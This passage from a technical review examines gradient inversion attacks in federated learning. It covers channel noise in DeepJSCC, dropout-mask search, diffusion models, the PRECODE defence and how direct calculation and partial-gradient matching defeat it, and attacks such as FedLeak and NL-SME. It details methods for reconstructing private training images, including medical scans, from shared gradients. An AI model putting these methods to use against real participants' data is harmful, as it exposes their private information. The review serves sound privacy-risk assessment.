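Adding noise to the invented two-pixel example shows when an attacker can solve for it. As before, the image is $(0.6, 0.2)$, the encoder weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$, the decoder weights are $(1, 0)$, and the loss is half the squared error. The latent value is 0.4. If the channel adds 0.1, the decoder receives 0.5 and outputs $(0.5, 0)$, so the error is $(-0.1, -0.2)$. The two gradients are

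$$\text{decoder: } 0.5 \times (-0.1, -0.2) = (-0.05, -0.10)$$

$$\text{encoder: } -0.1 \times (0.6, 0.2) = (-0.06, -0.02)$$

Without noise, the encoder gradient was $(-0.12, -0.04)$. Adding noise a quarter the size of the latent value (a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB) halved it, because the gradient is proportional to the reconstruction error and the noise halved the error in the first pixel. A well-trained DeepJSCC model makes small errors, and channel noise may cause much of the error that remains, so even weak noise could change its gradient considerably.

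Now let the attacker set the dummy output equal to the dummy input and treat the noise as another unknown. The encoder gradient is a multiple of the image, so the dummy image must be $t\,(3, 1)$ for some number $t$. If the decoder receives $r$, the error is $(r - 3t, -t)$, and matching both gradients requires

$$t(r - 3t) = -0.02, \qquad r(r - 3t) = -0.05, \qquad -tr = -0.10$$

Substituting $tr = 0.10$ into the first equation gives $t^2 = 0.04$. Pixel values can't be negative, so $t = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, which also satisfies the second equation. The attacker has recovered the image $(0.6, 0.2)$ and can subtract the latent value of 0.4 from $r$ to get the noise, 0.1.

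With only the encoder gradient, the attacker has just the first equation. Every positive $t$ satisfies it if the noise is $t - 0.02/t$. Four of these solutions are:

| Dummy image | Noise that makes it fit |
|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.10) | −0.10 |
| (0.42, 0.14) | 0 |
| (0.60, 0.20) | 0.10 |
| (0.90, 0.30) | 0.23 |

All four images have the right pattern, but only the third has the right brightness. An attacker who assumes zero noise gets the second image. If the true noise had been 0.01, the same assumption would have given about $(0.58, 0.19)$, which is nearly correct.

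The decoder gradient also shows that assuming zero noise is wrong. Without noise, any image of the form $t\,(3, 1)$ would give two equal decoder entries, but the observed entries are $-0.05$ and $-0.10$.

If the encoder had a bias, the noise would offer no protection. The bias gradient would be $-0.1$, and dividing the encoder's weight gradient by it gives $(0.6, 0.2)$. The noise changes the error signal, but that signal cancels in the division.

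The example leaves out DeepJSCC's power-rescaling layer, because rescaling a single positive number to a fixed power always gives the same result. The example also has more gradient entries than unknowns and is easy to solve by hand. Experiments are needed to show whether a search can find both the image and the noise in a deep network.

### Searching for dropout masks

Dropout is a common training method that randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The mask is the list of which units are on and which are off. As with channel noise, the party draws the mask privately and the attacker has to guess it.

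Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (*Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, 2022) first tried the attack of Geiping and colleagues without modelling the hidden dropout masks. An attacker can draw new masks at every step of the search, but then the dummy gradient keeps changing and the search can't converge. Turning dropout off gives a stable dummy gradient, but from a different network than the one the party used. On a small vision transformer and 32-by-32-pixel photographs, dropping a quarter of the units cut the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.87 to 0.01.

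They then gave the attacker the true masks, and the SSIM rose to 0.93. The gradient therefore contained enough information to recover the image, and the ordinary attack failed only because it used the wrong masks.

A real attacker wouldn't have the masks, so Scheliga and colleagues developed an attack that searches for them together with the image. It starts from random masks and lets their entries take any value between 0 and 1, because forcing each unit fully on or off made the search unstable. The attacker knows the dropout rate from the model's design and penalises masks that switch off too many or too few units. The table gives the SSIM for single images.

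| Network, images and dropout rate | No dropout | Dropout, ordinary attack | Dropout, mask search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet, 10% | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs, 25% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| LeNet, small photographs, 25% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

On the first two networks, the mask search does better than the ordinary attack does without dropout. Scheliga and colleagues suggest that correct masks help because the switched-off units produce zeros in the right places, leaving fewer gradient entries to match.

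Larger batches make the attack harder because each image has its own dropout masks. On the small vision transformer, SSIM fell below 0.6 with a dropout rate of at least 50 per cent and at least four images per batch. These results also come from untrained classifiers, and the attacker knew the labels.

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) still lists active dropout as a lightweight defence for language models. The image experiments don't directly refute this, but they show that a failed ordinary attack is weak evidence of protection.

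Channel noise is probably harder to infer than a dropout mask. When dropout switches off a unit, the unit passes zero to the next layer, so with a single image, every weight that multiplies its output has a gradient of exactly zero. Gaussian noise can take any value and doesn't produce this pattern of zero gradients.

### Secret noise in diffusion models

Attacks on diffusion models test whether continuous noise hides training images. Huang and colleagues' GIDM attack reached an SSIM of at least 0.91 on images of 128 by 128 pixels when the server had the noise and the step number. They designed GIDM+ for cases where the parties keep both secret. It searches for the image, noise and step number with three separate optimisers.

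The step number is a whole number, so it can't change gradually. GIDM+ instead keeps a score for every possible step and uses the step with the highest. It updates the image and the scores throughout, but updates the noise only in alternate blocks of 50 iterations and with a small learning rate. The table gives the SSIM for 32×32-pixel images when the attacker knows neither the noise nor the step.

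| Attack | SSIM |
|---|---|
| 2019 attack, adapted | 0.005 |
| Geiping and colleagues' attack, adapted | 0.25 |
| GIDM+ | 0.54 |

The two adapted attacks guessed the noise and step at random. GIDM+ did much better, but its reconstructions were still rough, with a mean squared error of 0.36. That is a PSNR of only about 10 dB if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models.

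GIDM and GIDM+ are different attacks, and they were tested on different images of different sizes. But an image of 32 by 32 pixels has a sixteenth as many values to find, which should make it easier to recover. The secret noise therefore probably explains much of the drop in quality. Huang and colleagues also found larger images difficult to recover without knowing the noise.

In a test on a single face, the search ran more smoothly when the attacker knew the step number, but it recovered the face either way. Huang and colleagues explain that the step number contains much less randomness than the noise. By analogy, an attacker targeting DeepJSCC might find the fading gain easier to infer than the noise vector, because in a slow-fading model the gain is one complex number per image.

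Secret noise probably hinders an attacker more in diffusion models than in DeepJSCC. A diffusion model's noise has as many values as the image, and the network receives only a mixture of the two. After recovering the mixture, the attacker still has to subtract the noise and rescale what remains. If the mixture contains the image at a tenth of its original strength, rescaling multiplies any error in the estimated noise by about ten. DeepJSCC's encoder receives the clean image, and at the compression ratio used above, the channel noise has a third as many values as the image.

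Hiding the noise also hides the diffusion model's training target, whereas an attacker on DeepJSCC knows that the target equals the input.

### A random layer designed as a defence

PRECODE, a defence for classifiers, resembles DeepJSCC more closely because it adds noise to features in the middle of a network. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021), in *PRECODE*, proposed it as a way to protect training data without adding noise to the gradients, which lowers accuracy. It inserts a variational bottleneck, which works as follows:

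1. A fully connected layer reads the features and outputs a list of means $\mu$ and a list of standard deviations $\sigma$.
2. The network draws random numbers $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and computes $b = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, entry by entry.
3. A second fully connected layer, the bottleneck's decoder, turns $b$ back into a feature list of the original length, which goes to the rest of the network.

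A term in the loss pushes the distribution of $b$ toward a standard normal, which makes the network less likely to shrink the noise to zero.

Scheliga and colleagues placed the PRECODE bottleneck just before the final layer and attacked 128 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its SSIM was at least 0.6. PRECODE cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero on two fully connected networks and from 42 per cent to zero on a LeNet. Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. They cautioned that they had tested only attacks that search for the image, not attacks that calculate it directly.

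A direct calculation defeated PRECODE within months. Balunović and colleagues attacked a fully connected network with PRECODE before its last layer. They divided the first layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient and recovered the images with a PSNR above 150 dB in every experiment. The random layer had changed the error signal, but that signal cancels in the division, as in the two-pixel example. Scheliga and colleagues later pointed out that removing the biases from all fully connected layers prevents this attack.

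### Leaving out the noisy gradients

PRECODE also has a weakness that doesn't depend on biases. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage*, tracked the dummy gradients during an attack on a protected network. The gradients of layers after the bottleneck's random draw varied widely from step to step, while those of earlier layers were steadier. An attacker can therefore ignore the later layers and match only the steadier gradients. They proposed also adding noise to the gradients of the layers before the bottleneck.

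Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*, tested this attack on a network with three convolutional layers and a final classification layer. This time, a reconstruction counted as a success if its SSIM reached 0.5. With PRECODE placed before the final layer, the ordinary attack recovered none of 128 photographs. An attacker who ignored the gradients of both the bottleneck's decoder and the final layer recovered 86 per cent, but one who ignored only one of these recovered none.

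This attack draws new random values at every step, without needing to find the original ones, and the remaining gradients still guide the search towards the image. Moving the bottleneck closer to the input leaves the attacker fewer usable gradients, as the next table shows.

| Position of PRECODE | Photographs recovered | Classification accuracy | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 96.9% | 62.5% | None |
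| After third convolutional layer | 85.9% | 62.7% | 9% |
| After second convolutional layer | 7.8% | 62.8% | 58% |
| After first convolutional layer | 0.8% | 60.2% | 114% |

Placing the bottleneck early protects the images but more than doubles the size of the model, because the bottleneck's fully connected layers must take much longer feature lists as input. Scheliga and colleagues therefore replaced them with convolutional layers, which need far fewer weights. The version they chose sits after the first convolutional layer and increases the parameter count by only 9.9 per cent. No reconstruction of the 128 photographs reached an SSIM of 0.5, and accuracy rose to 67.2 per cent. Protection was weaker on simpler images, and 7.8 per cent of chest X-rays were still recovered.

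The three search methods tried against the convolutional bottleneck all ignored the noisy gradients. Unlike the dropout attack, none of them searched for the random values. *SVDefense* (2025) tried such a search on the original PRECODE, optimising a dummy random vector together with the dummy images, and reports that the protection dropped significantly. The convolutional version might resist this attack better, but its success against the other attacks doesn't show that it would.

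*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) describes another successful attack on PRECODE. The attack targeted batches of 16 images, each 128 by 128 pixels, and updates covering five passes over the data. It searches over shrunken images, which cuts the unknown values per image from 49,152 to 3,072, then sharpens the result with a network trained on public photographs. The reconstructions were close to the originals apart from some artefacts, even though the attack also matched the gradients of the random layer. The sharpening network may have supplied some of the detail. An update covering five passes also combines several random draws, which may have averaged out part of the noise.

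### How far the results carry over to DeepJSCC

DeepJSCC's channel sits between its encoder and decoder, so the whole encoder comes before the noise. Kurka and Gündüz use the same number of convolutional layers on each side, so an attacker who ignores the decoder gradients still has those of about half the layers. The PRECODE results make this a sensible attack to try. But the PRECODE attacker knew the class label, whereas DeepJSCC's training target is the unknown image. Leaving out the decoder gradient can also remove the information needed to separate the image from the noise, as the two-pixel example shows.

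PRECODE learns its noise level during training, while a DeepJSCC designer usually chooses a signal-to-noise ratio. Protection measured at one of PRECODE's learned noise levels therefore can't be matched to a particular signal-to-noise ratio.

Even two DeepJSCC studies may define the signal-to-noise ratio differently. Kurka and Gündüz compare the noise with the average power of each transmitted symbol. *Differential Privacy in Feature Reconstruction Aided Federated Learning for Agent's Semantic Communication* scales the whole latent vector to length 1 but defines the ratio using the noise in a single entry. Taken literally, this definition would give a 1,024-entry vector at 20 dB about ten times as much total noise power as signal power.

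DeepJSCC's power-rescaling layer keeps the noise from becoming negligible as training proceeds, but the attacker knows the rescaling rule and can apply it to the dummy latent vector. An attacker who knows the signal-to-noise ratio also knows roughly how strong the noise should be, because the average power of 1,024 independent noise values usually falls within about 9 per cent of its expected value. The attacker could therefore penalise noise guesses that are too strong or too weak. This is similar to the penalty on dropout masks, but knowing the noise power rules out far fewer possibilities than knowing that every mask entry is either on or off.

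Batches make the attack harder still because each image gets its own noise. With the batches of 64 that Kurka and Gündüz use, an attacker would have to find 65,536 noise values as well as 196,608 pixel values, from a gradient with no more entries than that of a single image. The dropout attack had already weakened at batch sizes much smaller than 64, so success on single noisy images would not show that an attacker can recover a whole batch.

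Noise also complicates Meng and colleagues' proposal to constrain the input, latent vector and reconstruction together. With a noisy channel, the latent vector no longer determines the reconstruction, so the constraint would have to include the noise as another unknown.

The evidence from these other models doesn't support treating channel noise as a privacy defence. Designers choose the noise level to imitate a radio channel, without formally limiting what the gradient reveals, and an ordinary attack may fail only because it uses the wrong noise. The evidence also doesn't show that a better attack would succeed, since GIDM+ searched for the noise and still recovered only rough images.

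An experiment could settle much of this by attacking the same DeepJSCC gradients three times: with the true noise, with zero noise, and with a joint search for the image and noise. If the attack succeeds with the true noise but the joint search fails, the noise is protecting the images against that search. If the attack fails even with the true noise, something else is preventing recovery, such as the compression or the difficulty of the search. Repeating the test at several signal-to-noise ratios and batch sizes would show when the protection fails.

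## Does the attack work under realistic training conditions?

Most of the reconstructions described so far came from one image or a small batch, often with an untrained network and known labels. Real training rarely meets these conditions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, 2025) and Du, Hu and colleagues (*SoK*, 2024) varied them and concluded that an honest-but-curious server poses a limited threat in practice. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They recovered recognisable images from pretrained networks with batches of up to 64, and they blame earlier failures on poor search methods.

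### Batch size and resolution

A larger batch gives the attacker more pixel values to find, while the gradient keeps the same number of entries. Higher resolution has the same effect. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as one of 32 by 32.

Du and colleagues ran four attacks against a ResNet-18, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 to 512 pixels a side. The attacks worked well only on images smaller than about 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of fewer than about 30. At higher resolutions, searching among a generator's images worked better than searching over pixels. The reconstructions were worst at fine detail. One showed the outline of a clock but not the time, and others lost printed text and numbers.

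Guo and colleagues saw the same decline and proved an upper bound on the error that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, but the measurements are better evidence than the proof. The bound is on the total distance between the true batch and the reconstructed one, which would grow at this rate even if the average error per pixel stayed constant, so it doesn't explain why individual images get worse. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped objective with a single minimum, which gradient matching on a deep network does not have.

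### Unknown and repeated labels

When the target is a classifier, the attacker also doesn't know which labels a batch contains. Fan and colleagues estimated the labels from the last layer's gradient and got all of them right for batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, 97 per cent for batches of 64, and 92 per cent for batches of 128. Skipping this step lowered the PSNR of their reconstructions by 1 to 2 dB. Unknown labels are therefore a modest obstacle, and an attacker targeting DeepJSCC has no labels to infer.

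Repeated labels within a batch reduce reconstruction quality more. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The attack of Geiping and colleagues reached 22.0 dB when all four images came from different classes. Its score fell to 20.0 dB when two images shared a class, 18.4 dB when three did, and 14.0 dB when all four did.

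This happens because images of the same class produce similar gradients. When all four images shared a class, the gradient of any one of them had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more with the gradient of the whole batch. Four copies of a single image would therefore match the observed gradient almost as well as the true batch, so matching the gradient does little to separate the images.

### Several local steps

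After a party takes several local steps, the server gets an average of gradients, most of them computed at weights it doesn't have. Du and colleagues measured the effect by having a party train on the same four CIFAR-10 images at every step. The table gives the LPIPS of the reconstructions, where lower means closer to the original images.

| Local steps | Search over pixels | Search among a generator's images |
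|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |

Du and colleagues count an image as unrecognisable once its LPIPS exceeds 0.1. That threshold is strict, since Xia and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.119 for reconstructions with a PSNR of 26 dB, although LPIPS values also depend on the network used to compute them.

An attacker who knows the party's learning rate, batch size and number of steps can replay the training on dummy images. This produced better reconstructions in Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When the party made five passes over its data in batches of 16, the replay reached 14.9 dB, compared with 11.0 dB for an attacker who treated the update as a single gradient. Du and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same knowledge when a party took up to ten steps on different batches.

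They also say that a server usually doesn't have such details. That assumption seems to favor the defender too much, because federated averaging uses the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for every party, and the server that coordinates training often sets them.

### Trained weights

Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers for 100 rounds and attacked them throughout, but the attacks worked only in the early rounds. Against VGG-11, for example, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about round 15. As the networks learned, small changes to an image changed the gradient more abruptly, which makes the attack's search for the private image more likely to get stuck.

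Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a trained network gives different images more similar gradients. Both explanations may be true, since the attack's loss can vary sharply among nearby inputs and still be nearly the same for distant ones.

Fan and colleagues found a much smaller effect. With batches of 32 microscope images of lung and colon tissue, their attack reached 19.6 dB on randomly initialised weights and 17.7 dB on weights pretrained on ImageNet. Further rounds of training made little difference.

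### Depth, width and small design choices

The studies contradict each other most directly on model size. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 images from a ResNet-18. Fan and colleagues saw reconstructions improve from 17.7 to 18.9 dB when they replaced a ResNet-10 with a ResNet-34, and to 19.4 dB when they made the ResNet-10 five times wider.

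A larger network supplies more gradient entries, which should help the attack, but it also makes the objective harder to optimize. Guo and colleagues used the 2020 attack of Geiping and colleagues, which may have been unable to use the extra information.

Smaller architectural choices matter too. Skip connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and Du and colleagues found that cutting any one of them in a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 made the reconstructions much worse. On a small convolutional network, shrinking the filters from 3 by 3 pixels to a single pixel raised LPIPS from 0.004 to 0.151. Removing the pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, lowered LPIPS to zero at the reported precision.

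### Training mode and inference mode

In training mode, a batch-normalisation layer computes its mean and variance from the current batch, so the gradient depends on the unknown images in an additional, nonlinear way. In inference mode, the layer uses stored averages, so it only applies a fixed multiplication and addition.

Valadi and colleagues found that an attack's success can depend on whether the model is in training or inference mode. They attacked two versions of ResNet-18, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. The versions have the same depth and width, but one normalises before each convolution and the other after it. In training mode, only the first gave recognisable reconstructions. In inference mode, the second was vulnerable as well.

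To rule out a weak attack as the cause of the failures, they strengthened it with the batch's exact normalisation statistics, which they recovered from the stored ones as described earlier. That calculation is exact only for a single local step.

On the vulnerable ResNet-18, the exact statistics raised SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054, while statistics estimated from other images raised it to 0.040. The same attack scored 0.041 on the resistant version, where the reconstructions showed nothing meaningful, so the verdict depends much more on visual inspection than on the scores.

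### Following the objective from noise to the true image

A failed attack is ambiguous. The gradient may lack the information, or the search may have missed it. Valadi and colleagues built a probe to help separate the two, for use by a researcher who has the private image. The probe follows a straight path from random noise $x_0$ to the true image $x^*$:

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\, x^*$$

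At regular points along the path, it measures how much the gradient-matching objective falls after a small step towards the true image. It then tries ten random steps of the same length. The random steps are smooth patterns, because pixel-level noise would be too easy to beat. The score $\nu$ is the share of comparisons in which at least one random step lowers the objective more than the step towards the image. A score near 0 means that the objective clearly guides the search towards the image, and a score near 1 means that it gives a search starting from noise no useful direction.

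The full probe takes about 4,000 forward and backward passes. A single attack takes around 10,000 iterations, each of which requires more computation than one such pass.

Researchers tested the attack on five modern classifiers adapted to CIFAR-10, then on the standard versions of the same networks using one ImageNet photograph. ViT and the two Swin networks are transformers, ConvNeXt is convolutional, and MaxViT combines both designs.

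| Network | $\nu$, CIFAR-10 | Attack on CIFAR-10 version | Attack on ImageNet version | SSIM, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.00 | Succeeds from noise | Coarse structure and colour | 0.387 |
| SwinV2-T | 0.05 | Succeeds from noise | Traces of colour | 0.338 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | Needs a good starting image | Traces of colour | 0.343 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | Needs a good starting image | Noise | 0.017 |
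| MaxViT-T | 0.76 | Needs a good starting image | Mostly noise | 0.214 |

The adapted networks shrink the image less in their first layers, which preserves spatial detail. This probably explains part of the difference between the two versions of SwinV2-T, and it is a reason not to extrapolate from small images to large ones. On the standard Swin-T, the attack partly succeeded with a batch of one image, but not with two.

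The "good starting image" in the table was the private image itself, mixed with a controlled amount of noise. For the last three networks, the final image was better when the starting image had less noise. Valadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradients lack the necessary information.

For ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, reconstruction may also fail because the search gets stuck, rather than because information is missing. The objective points towards the image nearly everywhere on the path, and a stuck search would also finish near its starting point. Comparing gradients would help distinguish the two explanations. If a failed reconstruction matches the observed gradient as well as the true image does, information is missing, whereas a worse match means the search has failed.

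The study also tested only one target image in each setting, and the ImageNet target was chosen because Swin-T leaked it. On large images, the probe scored 0 for every network, including the resistant ones, because the random steps were too weak a comparison, so its scores can't help interpret the ImageNet results.

### Object detectors

Object detectors output a variable number of boxes and labels, and their loss combines errors in both. Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet, which are convolutional, and DETR, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer. They gave the attacker all the correct boxes and labels and tried to reconstruct one image at a time.

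| Detector and mode | $\nu$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano, training | 0.97 | No recognisable objects |
| YOLOv8-nano, inference | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet, training | 0.88 | No recognisable objects |
| RetinaNet, inference | 0.68 | No recognisable objects |
| DETR, both modes | 0.91 | No recognisable objects |

All three models resisted the attack in training mode. For a third to a half of the path towards the true image, a step straight towards that image worsened the gradient match. Only YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable in inference mode, which developers don't normally use to train it.

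RetinaNet has an intermediate score because its objective points to the image only over about the last 30 per cent of the path, which is too late to guide a search from noise. DETR has the same score in both modes because its batch-normalisation layers stay frozen during training and its other normalisation layers work the same way in each mode.

The attack on YOLOv8-nano succeeded only with extra numerical precision. The objective changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path, and at ordinary precision the attack produced a uniform image. Earlier researchers could have mistaken a rounding problem like this for resistance to the attack. The model had random weights, so the result doesn't show what a trained detector would leak.

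Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern classifiers and detectors as normally configured, if the server is honest and uses no learned model of what images look like. They acknowledge that GradViT, a 2022 attack, used statistics from a separate pretrained network to recover 224-by-224-pixel images from vision transformers.

Learned priors can also make an attack look more effective than it is. When Guo and colleagues replaced the private gradient with random numbers in an attack that searches a generator's latent codes, the attack still produced plausible images of the right class because it had the label.

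### A better search finds more

Fan and colleagues argue that many failed attacks never solved the matching problem. They attacked a small fully connected network for which only one image can produce the observed gradient. The standard search stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, while a copy of the true image with visible noise added had a distance below 0.1. The search had therefore not found the solution, and restarting it several times barely helped.

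Their analysis concerns how the step size limits the search. Let $D$ be the gradient distance, $x'$ the dummy image and $x$ the private one. Suppose the slope of $D$ points away from the private image strongly enough and isn't too steep:

$$\langle x'-x,\ \nabla D\rangle > \mu\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert \nabla D\rVert^2 < L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ then makes the squared distance between the dummy image and the private image less than $1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2 L$ times its previous value, so the dummy image is guaranteed to get closer if $\eta$ is below $2\mu/L$. In existing attacks, this limit was tiny and fluctuated from step to step.

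FedLeak is designed to raise the limit in two ways. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest magnitudes, which tend to respond most to the image. It also blends the slope at the dummy image with the slope at a nearby point, so that the step shrinks when the two differ. On batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, matching half the entries gave 21.3 dB, compared with 15.1 dB for matching all of them.

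Du and colleagues had noticed something similar when they attacked GoogLeNet using only the gradient of one early block, with 2.3 per cent of the parameters. The reconstruction improved, with LPIPS falling from 0.205 to 0.088. Because this gradient contains less information than the full one, the full-gradient attack was evidently limited by the search.

Fan and colleagues chose their test conditions after surveying how hospitals and software libraries use federated learning. Most of their experiments attack a ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives PSNR in decibels for a single local step.

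| Images | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20.1 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 23.4 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 18.4 | 17.7 | 16.1 |

The gradient alone can't explain all of these results. The gradient of a ResNet-10 has about 4.9 million entries, one per parameter, while 64 medical images at the resolution used contain 9.6 million values. Fan and colleagues argue that the gradient has far more entries than there are unknowns, but they illustrate this with small greyscale digits. For the large batches, some of the information must come from the penalty on rough images. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the reconstruction can still be fairly accurate.

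The attack weakened as parties took more local training steps. On images of lung and colon tissue, PSNR fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 15.6 dB after four and 13.6 dB after 12, which was one pass over a party's roughly 200 images. A flat grey picture can score about 12 dB, so 13.6 dB alone is weak evidence that the attack recovered an image.

Fan and colleagues therefore asked three volunteers whether reconstructed images showed essentially the same content as the originals. They judged that 20.4 per cent of FedLeak's reconstructions did, compared with 0.35 per cent for the earlier attack that searches over shrunken images. FedLeak's success rate is poor for an attacker who wants one particular scan, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept the exposure of one in five scans.

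### Reconstruction after hundreds of steps

Xia and colleagues' attack, NL-SME, handles many local steps without replaying them. An earlier attack, SME, looks for one point on the straight line between the starting and final weights at which the dummy images' gradient best matches the whole update. NL-SME lets this point move off the line but penalizes moving far. It computes the gradient at two points, one on each side, and compares the average of the two gradients with the update. The search adjusts the points and the dummy images together.

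The main test used 50 CIFAR-100 images, which a party processed in batches of 10. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Attack | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| FedLeak | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| SME | 21.5 | 18.2 |
| NL-SME | 26.1 | 23.9 |

Moving off the line accounts for most of the gain over SME. With 100 steps, it raised PSNR to 25.0 dB, and averaging two gradients added the remaining 1.1 dB. An attack took about 25 seconds on a consumer graphics card. More local steps do not always protect the data, since NL-SME worked best at 25 steps and got worse only beyond that.

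FedLeak loses its advantage here, probably because it treats the update as a gradient at the starting weights. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, each party took at most 12 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, so its weights stayed close to their starting values. Xia and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high and many more steps.

NL-SME was tested under easier conditions in other respects. The attacker knew the labels, and the networks were small, mostly untrained and in inference mode. In a test at several training stages, NL-SME still did better than the other attacks after 5 and 10 rounds.

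### Vision transformers with low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation trains and shares only a small set of added weights, so the attacker sees far fewer gradient entries. Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers fine-tuned this way and recovered small photographs and low-resolution faces fairly well, but they failed on full-size ImageNet pictures. Larger transformers leaked more, possibly because they also have more added weights.

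*Breaking the Privacy Promise* reports better reconstructions at intermediate resolutions. Its attack uses both a generator trained on similar images and the extra trainable position vectors described earlier, whose gradients reveal where each patch belongs. Adding these vectors improved PSNR by 7.8 dB on 128×128-pixel images of faces and by 11.7 dB on 64×64-pixel images of cars.

The main tests measure how much the changed architecture improves an existing attack, using one image and one local training step. The paper reports that the gains persist with larger batches and several steps, but the tests don't show that an ordinary transformer with low-rank adaptation leaks this much.

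### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Networks | Data behind one update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Modern ImageNet classifiers and detectors | One image, one step | Mostly nothing recognisable |
| Fan and colleagues | Mainly a pretrained ResNet-10 | 16 to 64 images in one step, or about 200 in 12 | 16 to 23 dB after one step, 13.6 dB after 12 |
| Xia and colleagues | Small, mostly untrained networks in inference mode | 50 images, 100 to 250 steps | 23 to 26 dB |
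| *Breaking the Privacy Promise* | Low-rank-adapted transformer with added position vectors | Mainly one image, one step | 8 to 12 dB better than without the vectors |

The sharpest conflict is between the first two rows. Valadi and colleagues tuned their attack carefully, but it still matches the whole gradient using the 2020 objective. They did not try FedLeak's changes, which made a difference of several decibels on a ResNet-10. Their failures are therefore good evidence about the limits of that family of attacks, but weaker evidence that the gradients lack the information needed to reconstruct the data.

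Fan and colleagues' protocol covers eight conditions that affect an attack, but not normalisation mode. In Valadi and colleagues' tests, changing that setting alone made attacks succeed on two networks where they had otherwise failed. FedLeak also did worst on the architecture closest to those Valadi and colleagues studied. On lung and colon tissue with batches of 32, it reached 15.6 dB against a vision transformer and 17.7 dB against the ResNet-10.

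The studies also define success differently. Du and colleagues would reject some reconstructions that Xia and colleagues present as successes, while Fan and colleagues describe a PSNR of 15 to 20 dB as high risk. Running FedLeak against Valadi and colleagues' networks in training mode, and having people judge the reconstructions, would resolve more of the dispute than comparing average scores again.

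### When the server alters the model

Large batches protect the parties much less if the server can change the model it sends out. In the first of two approaches Guo and colleagues tested, the server adds a layer near the input that sorts images by a simple property such as brightness, so that most images affect a different part of the gradient. With 1,000 sorting thresholds, they exactly recovered at least 60 images from batches of 64, for both small and full-size photographs.

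In the second approach, the server keeps the architecture but changes the weights so that one image dominates the gradient. The server still has to reconstruct that image by gradient matching, which remains harder with high-resolution images and complex networks. Trained networks leak more than untrained ones under this attack, but less when the server is honest.

Du and colleagues point out that some of these changes look odd, such as a huge fully connected layer at the front of an image network or large blocks of weights set to zero. Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that clients can detect tampering by inspecting the model or its gradients. Guo and colleagues recommend that clients check every model they receive.

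Those checks help only if someone performs them. A hospital's engineers might, but a phone user depends on software that the server's operator may have written. Participants would also find it hard to object to the position vectors in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*. The server announces them before training starts, they add almost no computation, and the paper reports that they improve the model's performance. The paper therefore calls the server honest-but-curious, although its operator chose an architecture that leaks more.

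### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

Uncertainty about these attacks has affected the Swedish medical pilot described earlier, which ended without an extension after the privacy regulator raised the risk in a 2023 report. Valadi and colleagues use the case to argue that overestimating the risk can end useful research, while underestimating it can expose patients' data.

According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish policy increasingly treats federated learning as a responsible way to share data, provided the specific risks have been assessed.

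Their experiments could not have settled the regulator's question, because they used images, whereas the pilot used tables of patient records. They warn against applying their reassuring results to medical imaging, which often uses small convolutional networks and low-resolution scans, much like the configurations they found vulnerable.

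## What has been shown for encoders trained for semantic communication?

Researchers disagree about classifiers, but they have tested attacks on them. Designers of federated DeepJSCC systems mostly measure image quality and training speed instead, and argue that their systems protect privacy because the images stay with their owners. The risk therefore has to be estimated largely from each system's design.

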